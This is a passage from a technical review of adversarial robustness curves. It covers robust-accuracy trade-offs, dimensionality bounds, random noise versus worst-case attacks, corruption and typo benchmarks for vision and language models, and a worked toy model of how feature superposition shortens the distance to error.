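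Tsipras and colleagues prove that a non-linear classifier can't avoid the problem under L∞ either. At ε = 2η, the attacker can give the weak features exactly the distribution they would have under the other label. If the strong feature is right 95% of the time, any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ then has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ, so 99% clean accuracy allows at most 19% robust accuracy. They also show that ordinary training makes a standard linear classifier, a support vector machine, rely heavily on the weak features if η is at least 4/√d. The trained classifier has over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy at 2η. Adversarial training instead gives a classifier that scores 95% on both.

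The same trade-off appears with real digits. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell 5s from 7s in MNIST, using only the pixels that correlated best with the label. Past a certain point, adding pixels that correlated less well raised clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, had already made a similar point with images of a single line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. They brightened every pixel by a small amount a in the first class and darkened every pixel by a in the second. A linear classifier can sort these images perfectly by total brightness, but an L∞ change of a is enough to fool it, even though a person can still see which way the line runs. Every image is equally far from an error, so accuracy on the L∞ curve drops from 100% to 0 at ε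 = a. A quadratic classifier can use the direction of the line instead, and they show for 2×2 images that an attacker must then visibly change the line itself.

### Non-robust features in real images

In these examples, the designers put the weak features in by hand. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) looks for them in ordinary photographs. It calls a feature useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation stays positive after the worst allowed perturbation of each input. A useful feature is non-robust if its correlation doesn't stay positive. In the example with d weak features, an attack lowers each one's correlation with the label from η to η − ε, so they are all non-robust once ε exceeds η.

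The main experiment went as follows:

1. Take a CIFAR-10 training image, say of a dog, and choose another class at random, say "ship".
2. Add a small perturbation that makes an ordinary network answer "ship".
3. Label the image "ship", although a person still sees a dog.
4. Do this for the whole training set, then train a new network on it from scratch.
5. Test the new network on the original, unperturbed test images with their correct labels.

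The new network scored 63.3%, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, every class had one fixed wrong label, so relying on what a person can see in the images would consistently lead to wrong answers. The network still scored 43.7%. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also help to classify ordinary images.

Ilyas and colleagues also rebuilt the training images so that, as far as possible, only the features used by an adversarially trained network remained useful for classification. A network trained normally on these images had substantial robust accuracy on the original test set. So the vulnerability comes partly from the features in the data, not only from the training method.

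In the random-label version, a little robust information can leak into the new training set, and Gabriel Goh showed that a classifier can get a small amount of accuracy from it. The fixed-label version doesn't have this problem, because any leaked robust information would lead the network to wrong answers. Preetum Nakkiran also constructed adversarial examples that don't exploit non-robust features, so these features can't account for every error. The experiments show that networks can learn from fragile patterns, but not how many such patterns a network combines, and that number sets the steepness in the linear example.

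### The number of input dimensions

An L∞ attacker can change every pixel by up to ε, so an image with more pixels allows more changes. Designers usually initialize each weight to a random value of typical size 1/√d, where d is the number of inputs to the unit, so that signals stay about the same size from layer to layer. If a single unit is connected to every pixel, the attack can shift its output by d contributions of about ε/√d each, or about ε√d in total. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that the same growth holds for a wide class of deep networks before training, almost regardless of their architecture.

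To test whether larger inputs still make networks more vulnerable after training, researchers enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained networks at each size. Accuracy didn't depend on image size, but the gradients grew in proportion to √d, where d is the number of input dimensions, and vulnerability rose with them. Stronger adversarial training weakened this trend and eventually removed it.

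Copying pixels can't make the task itself harder. A classifier could average each block of copies back into one pixel, and an L∞ perturbation of size ε would still change that average by at most ε. Its robustness curve would be the same as for the small images, so the extra vulnerability must come from the networks and their training.

A stronger claim is that high dimension makes adversarial examples inevitable for any classifier. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) has the best-known proof. Scale the inputs to a cube with sides of length 1, and let U be the highest probability density that a class reaches anywhere in it. If the classifier assigns less than half the cube's volume to that class, the class's robust accuracy under L2 is at most

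U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

If ten classes divided the cube evenly, U would be 10 and robust accuracy at ε = 1 could not exceed about 7%. A perturbation of length 1 is small for inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 numbers, because two random points in a cube of that dimension are typically about 23 apart. The proof uses concentration of measure, the fact that in many dimensions, nearly all of a region that fills less than half the cube lies close to the region's boundary.

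*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reviews another group of arguments, which start from ordinary test errors. Suppose the inputs in a class vary with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 in every dimension, and a classifier gets 99.9% of them right. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, its L2 curve for that class can't lie above Φ(3 − ε), which is the curve of the averaging classifier. At least half the inputs are therefore within a distance of 3 from an error, although in 10,000 dimensions they typically lie about 100 from the centre of their class.

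The usual reply is that images aren't spread out like this. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that neighbouring pixels become more alike as resolution rises, so images fill less and less of the available space, and extra detail ought to help a classifier. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated, meaning that nearly all of it lies in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the dimension. Concentration isn't sufficient, because the classes also have to be far enough apart.

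Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) ran the latest test in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. They fitted a box around each image class and found that its volume shrank at least exponentially as the number of dimensions grew. With boxes this small, U is so large that the bound on robust accuracy exceeds 100% and rules nothing out. The estimate is rough, because they had too few photographs and supplemented them with flipped, rotated and cropped copies. Still, it undermines the claim that the theorem applies to real images.

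Adversarial examples nonetheless became easier to find at higher resolution. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks on three image collections, with the same pictures at 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. For each network, they measured the mean squared change per pixel value needed to make it misclassify 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The change needed fell as resolution rose, for both standard and defended networks. They leave open whether the cause is geometry combined with the data, or the design of the networks.

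"Easier" here refers to the average change per value, not the total length of the perturbation. For one network, an EfficientNet that compresses its inputs as a defence, the mean squared change fell from 2.94 × 10⁻⁵ at 64 pixels to 6.63 × 10⁻⁶ at 400. But the larger image has 39 times as many values. Multiplying each mean by the number of values and taking the square root gives an L2 length of 0.60 at 64 pixels and 1.78 at 400. On an ordinary L2 plot, the network would therefore look more robust at the higher resolution. Whether more dimensions make a curve fall earlier can depend on how we measure ε.

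### Training at one perturbation size

Adversarial training usually sets a single limit on ε. It penalises errors within that limit but does not reward moving them further out. Suppose five inputs would otherwise have distances to error of 0.04, 0.07, 0.12, 0.2 and 0.3, and training at ε = 0.1 moves the first two out to 0.11. Accuracy then stays at 100% until ε reaches 0.11 and falls to 40% by 0.12.

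Risse and colleagues saw something like this in networks trained with a method that combines adversarial training with a penalty for small margins. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), the L∞ limit in training was 0.1, and both curves change slope at about that value. They say only that this could be a sign of overfitting to the perturbation size used in training, and they report no such kink for CIFAR-10 or a set of German traffic signs, where the limits were smaller. If two networks differ in both crowding and training limit, the steepness of their curves near those limits could reflect the training rather than the crowding.

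### How far apart the classes are

Even a perfect classifier can't keep its curve up forever, because images of different classes are only so far apart. Suppose two images from different classes are a distance D apart. The point halfway between them is D/2 from each, and whatever label the classifier gives it is wrong for at least one of the two. So at least one of them has a distance to error of D/2 or less. Risse and colleagues measured the smallest L∞ distance between classes in several collections, with pixel values from 0 to 1:

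| Images | Smallest distance between classes (L∞) | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.27 | 0.135 |
| German traffic signs | 0.07 | 0.035 |

These distances come from samples of 10,000 images per dataset, and a larger sample could only reduce them. A robustness of 0.3 is a sensible goal for MNIST but out of reach for the closest traffic signs. The ranking of the datasets also depends on the norm. In L2, the closest two images from different classes are 3.61 apart in CIFAR-10 but only 3.03 apart in MNIST.

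The spacing also affects how abrupt the best possible curve is. A classifier that gives every point the label of the nearest MNIST image in the sample would be 100% accurate on those images up to ε = 0.44. Any classifier's accuracy must fall to the level of guessing by ε = 0.5, so this one's has to collapse between 0.44 and 0.5. In CIFAR-10, the distance from an image to the nearest one of another class ranges from 0.27 to 0.70. The same kind of classifier is therefore guaranteed to be correct only up to ε = 0.135 for some images but up to 0.35 for others, and its curve can fall more gradually.

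Trained networks usually fail long before they reach these limits. Risse and colleagues found that a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training had a robust accuracy of 40% at a perturbation size of 1/255 and 1% at 4/255 (about 0.016). The closest pair of images would allow a perturbation of 0.135, roughly nine times as large, so the spacing of the data can't explain why this network's accuracy falls so early.

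## How does the fall differ for random noise, natural corruptions and text edits?

A curve can also plot average accuracy under random perturbations. Each test image receives noise of length ε in a random direction, and the curve shows the fraction of images classified correctly at each ε. If 1% of the possible noise vectors cause an error on an image, that image counts as 99% right in the average but as wrong for robust accuracy. For the same classifier and L2 size, the random-noise curve can therefore never lie below the robustness curve, and it usually lies far above it.

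The random-noise curve is also much easier to measure. It doesn't require a search for the worst perturbation, so a weak attack can't inflate the measured accuracy, and the only error comes from sampling. But the curve can rise as well as fall, because noise sometimes pushes a misclassified image across the decision boundary into the correct class.

### Why random noise does so little

Take a linear classifier with two classes and a correctly classified image at L2 distance r from the boundary. An attacker needs a perturbation of length r. Random noise of length ε spreads over all d dimensions. The squares of its d components add up to ε², and on average they are equal, so each is about ε²/d. The noise therefore moves the image towards or away from the boundary by only about ε/√d. When d is large, this movement is close to normally distributed with standard deviation ε/√d, and it causes an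 error only if it carries the image at least r towards the boundary. The probability of an error is therefore about

Φ(−r√d/ε).

CIFAR-10 images have d = 3,072, so √d is about 55. Random noise must therefore be about 55 times as long as the shortest attack for its typical movement to equal r, and at that length the error rate is still only Φ(−1) ≈ 16%. Noise about 24 times as long as the attack gives an error rate of 1%.

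Under L∞, the gap between random noise and an attack depends on the classifier's weights. If noise randomly adds or subtracts ε at each pixel, the classifier's total changes by about ε‖w‖2, while an attack changes it by ε‖w‖1. If all the weights are the same size, the attack changes the total √d times as much as the noise. If only one weight is non-zero, the two changes are the same size, though the noise goes in the harmless direction half the time. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) shows that the factor is about √d for a range of norms if the weights are random. Random contributions mostly cancel, including any interference between tightly packed features, while an attacker can make them add up.

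A random-noise curve also hides how abruptly the robustness curve falls. Suppose every CIFAR-10 image is correctly classified and lies at L2 distance 0.2 from a linear boundary:

| ε (L2) | Robust accuracy | Average accuracy under random noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 98.7% |
| 10 | 0% | 86.6% |
| 20 | 0% | 71.0% |
| 50 | 0% | 58.8% |

The robustness curve drops in a single step. The random curve falls slowly and levels off at 50%, because very large noise is equally likely to put the image on either side of the boundary. A gradual fall under random noise is therefore not evidence that the distances to error vary.

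### Tests of the √d gap

Fawzi and colleagues proved a version of this result in 2015. They defined robustness to random noise as the greatest noise length at which at most 1% of random directions change the classifier's answer (the theorem also covers other small percentages). For a linear classifier, this length is between about 0.31√d and 1.07√d times the distance to the boundary. The normal approximation gives a multiple of 0.43√d, which is 12 for MNIST and 24 for CIFAR-10.

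They then measured both lengths for support vector machines, on images scaled to length 1:

| Task | Boundary | Average distance to boundary | Average noise length for 1% changed answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 or 5 | Linear | 0.08 | 0.97 | 12 |
| MNIST, 4 or 5 | Cubic | 0.24 | 2.51 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10, airplane or automobile | Linear | 0.04 | 0.94 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10, airplane or automobile | Cubic | 0.04 | 0.89 | 22 |

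The ratios for the linear classifiers match the prediction almost exactly, though the distances are rounded so heavily that the CIFAR-10 ratios could be off by a few units. The ratios for the cubic classifiers are only slightly lower, so the gap doesn't depend on a perfectly straight boundary.

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended the theory to deep networks and to attackers with limited control. The attacker gets m random directions and can combine them freely, so m = 1 is random noise and m = d, the input dimension, is an ordinary attack. The shortest successful perturbation is about √(d/m) times as long as the worst-case one, provided the boundaries between pairs of classes are nearly flat close to the image.

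They tested the formula on 1,000 images for each of four networks, including VGG-19, a deep ImageNet classifier. An attacker who controlled 1% of the dimensions should have needed a perturbation ten times as long as the worst-case one. The perturbations were on average between 4% and 10% longer than predicted. For ImageNet, random noise has to be about 400 (√d) times as long as the worst-case perturbation, so an attacker restricted to 1% of the dimensions still needs a perturbation only about 1/40 as long as random noise.

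The relation also works in reverse, so the error rate under random noise gives an estimate of the distance to the nearest error. If a linear classifier gets 1% of noisy copies wrong when the noise has standard deviation 0.1 per pixel, the boundary is 0.1 × 2.33 ≈ 0.23 away. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) found that, for neural networks, this linear prediction is close to the actual distance on most test images. The prediction would be far off if the errors around an image all lay outside a large sphere centred on it, because the nearest error would then be about as far away as the noisy copies. The estimate also fails when errors are too rare to appear in random trials.

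### Blur, fog and other graded corruptions

Bad weather, poor focus and compression degrade real images more often than evenly random noise does. The standard test for this kind of damage is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes it as 19 corruptions, each applied to every ImageNet validation photograph at five severity levels. Many researchers use a subset of 15. Plotting accuracy against severity gives one curve per corruption. These are also average-case curves, because the test doesn't search for the version of each corruption that would fool the classifier.

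A benchmark's designers choose its severity levels, and the steps between levels aren't equal. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for models that count people in crowds, lists the settings for its three levels. The standard deviation of Gaussian noise is 0.010, 0.025 and 0.050, so the last step doubles the noise. For a fixed pattern of sensor noise, the column setting is 0.002, 0.008 and 0.012, so the first step quadruples it and the last raises it by half. Blur is measured in different units from the noise.

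The steepness of a severity curve therefore depends partly on how far apart the designers set the levels. In *CrowdCC*, average degradation from far-field defocus rose from 17.71% at the lightest level to 181.89% at the heaviest, the sharpest rise of any of the 23 corruptions. The models may be especially sensitive to defocus, or its levels may be further apart. A steeper curve for blur than for fog therefore doesn't show that a model is more fragile to blur, though we can still compare two models at the same level of the same corruption.

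Measuring every corruption by its L2 length would give a common unit, but corruptions of equal length can still differ in how much visible damage they do. For example, shifting a finely striped photograph by one pixel can produce a large L2 change that a person would hardly notice.

Recent papers on vision models differ in which corruption levels they use. *SwordBench* (2026) tested CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Gaussian noise noticeably lowered its accuracy starting at level 3, and shot noise (the grain in photographs taken in low light) starting at level 4. Accuracy dropped most at level 5, but the main experiments leave that level out because the corruption often hides the object. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) follows earlier papers in using only level 5, so its results give a single point instead of a curve.

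The choice of images also affects the curve. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) builds a test with 19 corruptions at five severity levels for models that answer questions about images. It starts with 4,000 questions and favours those whose answers change as severity rises. This is sensible for studying failures, but a curve from such a test will probably fall faster than one from ordinary images.

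### How large is a change to a text?

Text can't be changed in steps as small as 1/255, as a pixel can, so researchers usually count edits. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) lists several measures. Hamming distance is the number of positions where two texts have different tokens (words or pieces of words), with typical limits of 1 to 5. Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other, with typical limits of 1 to 10.

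Neither measure tracks meaning well. Changing "The film was good" to "The film was goid" takes one character edit and leaves the meaning clear. Adding "not" takes four, including the space, and reverses the meaning. Rewriting the sentence as "I enjoyed the movie" takes many more but barely changes the meaning. An evaluator who allows every edit up to some size therefore has to check that the edits haven't changed the correct answer.

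We can also measure distance in embedding space, where a language model represents each token as a vector. All the usual norms apply there, but most points in that space don't correspond to any token. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measured the distances between tokens for BERT-tiny, a very small language model with a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens. The closest two tokens are 0.030 apart in L∞, and the median distance from a token to its nearest neighbour is 0.106. The perturbations it certifies have size 0.001 to 0.002, so none of them could turn one token into another. A curve over such sizes therefore applies only to an attacker who can alter the vectors directly.

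*Support Tokens, Stability Margins, and a New Foundation for Robust LLMs* (2026) added Gaussian noise to every token's embedding vector and compared an ordinary model with one trained to keep a larger stability margin. The second model degraded less, and its advantage grew as the noise increased.

Finding the worst-case edit means considering many possibilities even at distance 1, because any character can change to any other and a new one can go anywhere. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) avoid checking each edit by using a Lipschitz constant, as researchers do for images, but measuring it per character edit. On AG-News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, they certified 38.80% accuracy at distance 1 and 13.93% at distance 2. These figures are lower bounds on accuracy under worst-case edits, and they apply only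 to small convolutional networks built for this kind of certification.

### Language models under typos

Most tests of large language models use random edits. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, tested 18 open models in 12 languages, with typos at rates of 0, 10, 40 and 70 per 100 words. Their program, MulTypo, imitates human typing. It is more likely to alter longer words, replaces letters with those on neighbouring keys, swaps adjacent letters only if different hands type them, and does not change numbers. They compared it with a naive program that ignores the keyboard layout.

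The scores below are for Gemma 3 4B, averaged over English, German, French and Hindi. The inference task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

| Typos per 100 words | Maths, MulTypo | Maths, naive | Inference, MulTypo | Inference, naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53.8% | 46.9% | 55.8% | 56.3% |
| 40 | 42.7% | 26.0% | 49.3% | 48.8% |
| 70 | 38.8% | 12.0% | 43.2% | 40.7% |

At 70 typos per 100 words, the maths score is more than three times as high with MulTypo as with naive typos, so the number of edits predicts the damage poorly. Zhao and colleagues suggest this gap arises because models have seen realistic typos in their training data. If the naive program doesn't protect numbers, part of the gap could also come from edits that change the problem itself. That would fit the inference results, where the gap at the same rate is only 2.5 points.

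Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, used far heavier noise, inserting invisible Unicode characters after every character of school maths problems. The text looks the same on screen, but its Levenshtein distance from the original is at least the original's length. With 0, 1, 2 and 3 insertions per character, Qwen3-30B without its reasoning mode scored 94.1%, 43.4%, 4.7% and 2.6%. DeepSeek-Reasoner's score fell only from 94.4% with no insertions to 70.6% with three.

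The insertions also split words into single characters, but splitting alone does little harm. Qwen3-30B still scored 91.4% when Zhuo and colleagues split the words without adding noise. Changing the prompt had a larger effect. At one insertion per character, showing the model one example of how to clean up a noisy problem raised its score from 43.4% to 78.8%. A language model's robustness curve therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

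Their results also show why it matters whether we count edits as a rate or a total. They put irrelevant background text in front of each problem and added one invisible character after every character of the whole text. Accuracy was 43.4% with no background text and 5.2% with the longest. Without the invisible characters, the same background lowered accuracy by less than one point. Both noisy tests had the same edit rate, but the longer text contained more edits in total.

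Lighter edits do much less damage. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested six models on French questions edited at low and high intensity. Keyboard typos were the most harmful, and at high intensity they lowered accuracy by 0.89 to 4.02 percentage points, a net loss of 10 to 45 correct answers out of 1,120. For some models, higher intensity didn't always cause a larger loss, but differences this small could easily be due to chance.

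Larger models generally tolerate typos better. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) put typos in 1 to 16 tokens and tested each model only on questions it had answered correctly without them, so every curve starts at 100%. The larger models stayed accurate with more typos. Choosing questions this way removes differences in clean accuracy, but it gives each model its own set, and a stronger model's set may include harder questions.

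A flat curve also needs careful interpretation. In *LANTERN* (2026), accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell steadily as the rate of typos rose, while accuracy on the harder MMLU-Pro barely moved. The models may cope better with typos on the harder exam, or their accuracy may have started so close to chance that it had little room to fall.

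## Why would packing in more features make accuracy fall sooner?

A classifier small enough to draw shows how packing in more features can allow smaller perturbations to cause errors. The calculation isn't from a published paper, but it uses only school trigonometry, so it's easy to check.

### Features around a circle

The input is a list of n numbers, each giving the strength of one feature. Each feature has an arrow of length 1 on the sheet. The arrows point out from the centre and are evenly spaced, so neighbours are 360/n degrees (2π/n radians) apart. Like the pentagon network, this network scales each arrow by its feature's strength, adds the scaled arrows into a hidden vector of two numbers, and reads off each feature with a dot product, but it returns only the feature with the largest reading.

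Suppose one feature is active with strength a and all the others are zero. The hidden vector then has length a and lies along the active feature's arrow. That feature's reading is a, while its neighbours' readings are a·cos(2π/n), which is always smaller. The network therefore gets every unperturbed input right, even with 1,000 arrows on the sheet, so in this model crowding can lower accuracy only when the input is perturbed.

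To cause an error, an attacker has to push the hidden vector to the line halfway between the active arrow and a neighbouring one, where their readings tie. This line is at an angle of π/n to the active arrow, so the hidden vector lies a·sin(π/n) away from it. This distance is 0.71a for four features and 0.26a for 12.

But the attacker changes the inputs, not the hidden vector itself, and can nudge all n inputs at once. The most efficient way to push the hidden vector in a given direction is to change each input in proportion to the cosine of the angle between its arrow and that direction. Inputs whose arrows point that way go up, inputs whose arrows point the opposite way go down, and inputs at right angles stay as they are. If each input changes by t times its cosine, it moves the hidden vector in the chosen direction by t times the cosine squared. With three or more evenly spaced arrows,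 the squared cosines average ½, so the total movement is tn/2, and the sideways movements cancel. The L2 length of the perturbation is t√(n/2). Each unit of perturbation therefore moves the hidden vector by √(n/2), and the distance to error is

d(x) = a · sin(π/n) · √(2/n).

Extra features shorten this distance in two ways: the boundary moves closer, and the attacker has more inputs to push with.

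The curve also depends on how the strength a varies from one input to the next. If a is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the L2 curve is a straight line that starts at 100% and has slope −√(n/2)/sin(π/n).

| Features in the plane | Distance to error when a = 1 | Accuracy lost per unit of ε | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.707 | 1.41 | 86% |
| 4 | 0.500 | 2.00 | 80% |
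| 6 | 0.289 | 3.46 | 65% |
| 8 | 0.191 | 5.23 | 48% |
| 12 | 0.106 | 9.46 | 5% |

An accuracy loss of 2.00 per unit means that accuracy drops 20 percentage points for every 0.1 increase in ε. In this example, going from four features to 12 makes the curve fall 4.7 times as steeply and reach zero at an ε 4.7 times smaller.

The steepness depends on the spread of strengths, though. If every active feature has strength 1, all inputs are the same distance from an error, so each curve is a single vertical step. Crowding moves that step from ε = 0.5 with four features to 0.106 with 12, but doesn't change its steepness. If the strengths range evenly from 0.5 to 1, the four-feature curve stays flat until ε = 0.25 and reaches zero at 0.5, while the 12-feature curve does so at 0.053 and 0.106.

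In every case, packing in more features squeezes the curve closer to ε = 0 without changing its shape, which depends on the distribution of strengths.

### Why three features cost nothing

Unlike the planar network, a network with a separate dimension for every feature has all its arrows at right angles, so each reading equals the corresponding input. The smallest perturbation that changes its answer lowers the active input to a/2 and raises another one to a/2. Its L2 size is √(a²/4 + a²/4) ≈ 0.707a.

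At that point the two features are equally strong, and pushing further would change the right answer. Any shorter perturbation leaves the original feature the strongest in the input, so a network that fails before 0.707a is wrong. In experiments on a similar task, Stevinson and colleagues apply this test by recomputing the true class after each attack and counting the attack as a success only if that class hasn't changed.

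Three features in the plane have the same distance to error, 0.707a, as three features in three dimensions. Their arrows are 120 degrees apart, so every overlap is −½, and the reading for feature j is

xⱼ − ½(the other two inputs) = 1.5xⱼ − ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃).

The last term, which comes from interference, is the same for all three features, so it can't affect which reading is largest. The network therefore returns the strongest feature for every input, even when several features are active.

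*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same triangle to show how superposition can destroy information. If all three features are active with equal strength, the arrows add up to zero, and no decoder can tell that input from an empty one. This is a serious failure for a network that has to reconstruct its inputs, but it doesn't harm one that only has to find the strongest feature, because the three features are tied.

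The same exception occurs in other dimensions. Two opposite arrows on a line also give 0.707a, as do four arrows pointing to the corners of a regular tetrahedron in three dimensions. In general, m dimensions can hold m + 1 features without losing robustness if every pair has the same negative overlap. This arrangement is called a simplex.

Pang, Du and Zhu (2018) also arrived at the simplex, in *Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks*, by asking where to put the centres of several equally likely classes, each a round Gaussian cloud, so that the closest two centres are as far apart as possible. If no centre may lie further than a fixed distance from the origin, the best arrangement is a simplex, which is possible for up to p + 1 classes in p dimensions. For three centres at distance a from the origin, their formula puts the nearest boundary 0.866a from each centre, which equals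 the a·sin(60°) in the planar network and is further than the 0.707a for arrows at right angles. In the planar network, the attacker's extra leverage of √(3/2) exactly cancels this gain.

So in two dimensions, the number of features can rise from two to three (from 1 to 1.5 per dimension) without making the classifier easier to fool. It starts to become easier to fool when a feature interferes more with some competing features than with others.

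### Four features, and an error to inspect

If four arrows point right, up, left and down, the hidden vector is (x₁ − x₃, x₂ − x₄). The starting input (1, 0, 0, 0) gives readings of 1, 0, −1 and 0.

Adding the perturbation 0.26 × (−1, 1, 1, −1), which has an L2 length of 0.52, changes the input to (0.74, 0.26, 0.26, −0.26) and the hidden vector to (0.48, 0.52). The network now returns feature 2, although feature 1 is still almost three times as strong as any other feature in the input.

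Features 1 and 2 don't interfere with each other, because their arrows are at right angles. The attacker exploits the other two features by raising the third input, which lowers the reading for feature 1, and lowering the fourth, which raises the reading for feature 2. In an uncrowded network, neither change would affect either reading.

The fourth input is negative here, which makes sense only if a feature can have negative strength. If no input can go below zero, the attacker can't use some of these perturbations. The shortest perturbation for four features is then (−⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0), with length 0.577 instead of 0.5. For 12 features, the distance rises from 0.106a to 0.148a. Both distances are longer with this restriction, but still well below 0.707a.

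The choice of norm matters more. With four features, crowding leaves the L1 distance at a but halves the L∞ distance, from 0.5a to 0.25a. With 12 features, the distance is 27% of its uncrowded value under L1, 15% under L2 and 7% under L∞. The more a norm allows small changes to many inputs, the more crowding shortens the distance.

### More than two dimensions

The same argument works in m dimensions if the n feature directions are evenly spread, meaning that their squared dot products with any unit vector add up to n/m. In the notation of Shi and colleagues, the condition is WWᵀ = (n/m)I, where the columns of W are the n directions and I is the identity matrix. Each unit of well-aimed perturbation then moves the hidden vector by √(n/m).

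Let c be the overlap (dot product) between the active feature's direction and its nearest neighbour's. Their readings are a and ac, so the gap between them is a(1 − c). To close it, the attacker pushes along the difference of the two directions, which has length √(2(1 − c)). The hidden vector is therefore a√((1 − c)/2) from the boundary, and the distance in input space is

d(x) = a · √((1 − c)/2) · √(m/n).

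In the plane, c = cos(2π/n), and the formula reduces to the earlier one.

How small can the overlaps be? Shi and colleagues give a lower bound for n directions of length 1. If we square the overlap of each feature with every other feature and add up the results, the total is at least n(n − m)/m. There are n(n − 1) terms in the sum, so their average is at least (n − m)/(m(n − 1)). The largest overlap can't be smaller than the square root of the average, so some pair must have an overlap of size at least

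√((n − m)/(m(n − 1))).

The Welch bound is the lowest possible value for the largest overlap between any two features. For 100 features in 20 dimensions, it is 0.20. If the nearest features overlap by exactly that amount, the distance to error is about 0.28a, compared with 0.71a for 100 features in 100 dimensions.

This case is idealised. *Tables of the existence of equiangular tight frames* (2015) explains that a set of directions reaches the bound only if it is evenly spread and all its overlaps are the same size, as in the triangle and the tetrahedron. *On the structures of Grassmannian frames* (2017) shows that for some numbers of features and dimensions, no evenly spread arrangement achieves the smallest possible worst overlap. The bound also depends only on the size of each overlap, not its sign, although a neighbour with a negative overlap is further away than one at right angles.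 For 12 features in the plane, the bound is 0.67, but neighbouring arrows overlap by 0.87.

The exact overlap has little effect on the distance when there are many dimensions. Every row of the table below has five features per dimension. The first row uses the true overlap, and the other two use the Welch bound.

| Features | Dimensions | Nearest overlap | Distance to error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.81 | 0.14a |
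| 100 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.28a |
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.06 | 0.31a |

Between the second and third rows, the nearest overlap shrinks by more than two thirds, but the distance rises by only 8%. Even if c were zero, the distance would be only 0.32a. So even when every overlap in a wide network is tiny, the distance can be less than half of what it would be without crowding.

### Many small overlaps add up

The best attack on the network with 100 features in 20 dimensions lowers the active input by 0.08a and raises its rival by 0.08a. It changes each of the other 98 inputs by no more than 0.04a, and typically by about 0.026a. The active feature then has a true strength of 0.92a and its rival 0.08a, yet the network's readings of the two are equal.

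The two rivals account for only 16% of the attack's effect, and the other 98 inputs account for 84%. An attacker who could change only the rivals would have to make them equally strong, which takes a perturbation of 0.707a however much they overlap. All of the extra vulnerability therefore comes from features that are irrelevant to the choice between the two rivals. The rivals' overlap still matters because it narrows the gap that changes to the other features have to close.

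Gorton and Lewis show a similar pattern in their trained toy networks. In the non-robust networks, ordinary inputs activate a few features that interfere little with each other, while adversarial inputs activate many interfering features at once.

The pushes from random noise aren't coordinated in this way. If noise of total L2 length ε is spread evenly over all n inputs, its typical movement along any one direction in the hidden space is ε/√m, which doesn't depend on n. In 20 dimensions that is 0.22ε, whether the network holds 20 features or 100, while an attacker's push grows from ε to 2.24ε over the same range. At a fixed width, then, extra features strengthen the attacker's push but not the noise's, although they may bring the boundaries closer for both.

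A network with 100 dimensions for its 100 features is still more resistant to noise than the crowded one. The same noise moves its hidden vector only 0.1ε towards a given boundary, because the noise spreads over more dimensions. If we instead fix the size of the noise on each input, the total length of the noise grows with √n, and its effect at a fixed width grows with the number of features.

### The optimal perturbation

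Stevinson and colleagues prove a rule for finding these attacks that holds even when the directions aren't evenly spread. Their network turns an input x into a hidden vector Wₑx, where each column of the matrix Wₑ is the direction along which the network writes one entry of x. It then scores each class k by taking the dot product of the hidden vector with a reading direction wₖ. Training sets the writing and reading directions separately, but in practice they end up close to each other.

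Their Proposition 1 concerns an attacker who wants to raise the score of class k relative to class j, using a perturbation of L2 length at most ε. The best choice is proportional to

Wₑᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ).

The gap between the two scores is a linear function of the input, and this vector contains the function's weights. The best L2 attack is therefore parallel to this vector, as for any linear classifier.

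Each entry of the vector is how strongly one input leaks into class k minus how strongly it leaks into class j. The attack doesn't change an input that leaks equally into both. For the four arrows, switching from feature 1 to feature 2 gives (−1, 1, 1, −1), the pattern in the worked example. For the triangle it gives (−1.5, 1.5, 0), so changing the third feature doesn't help the attacker.

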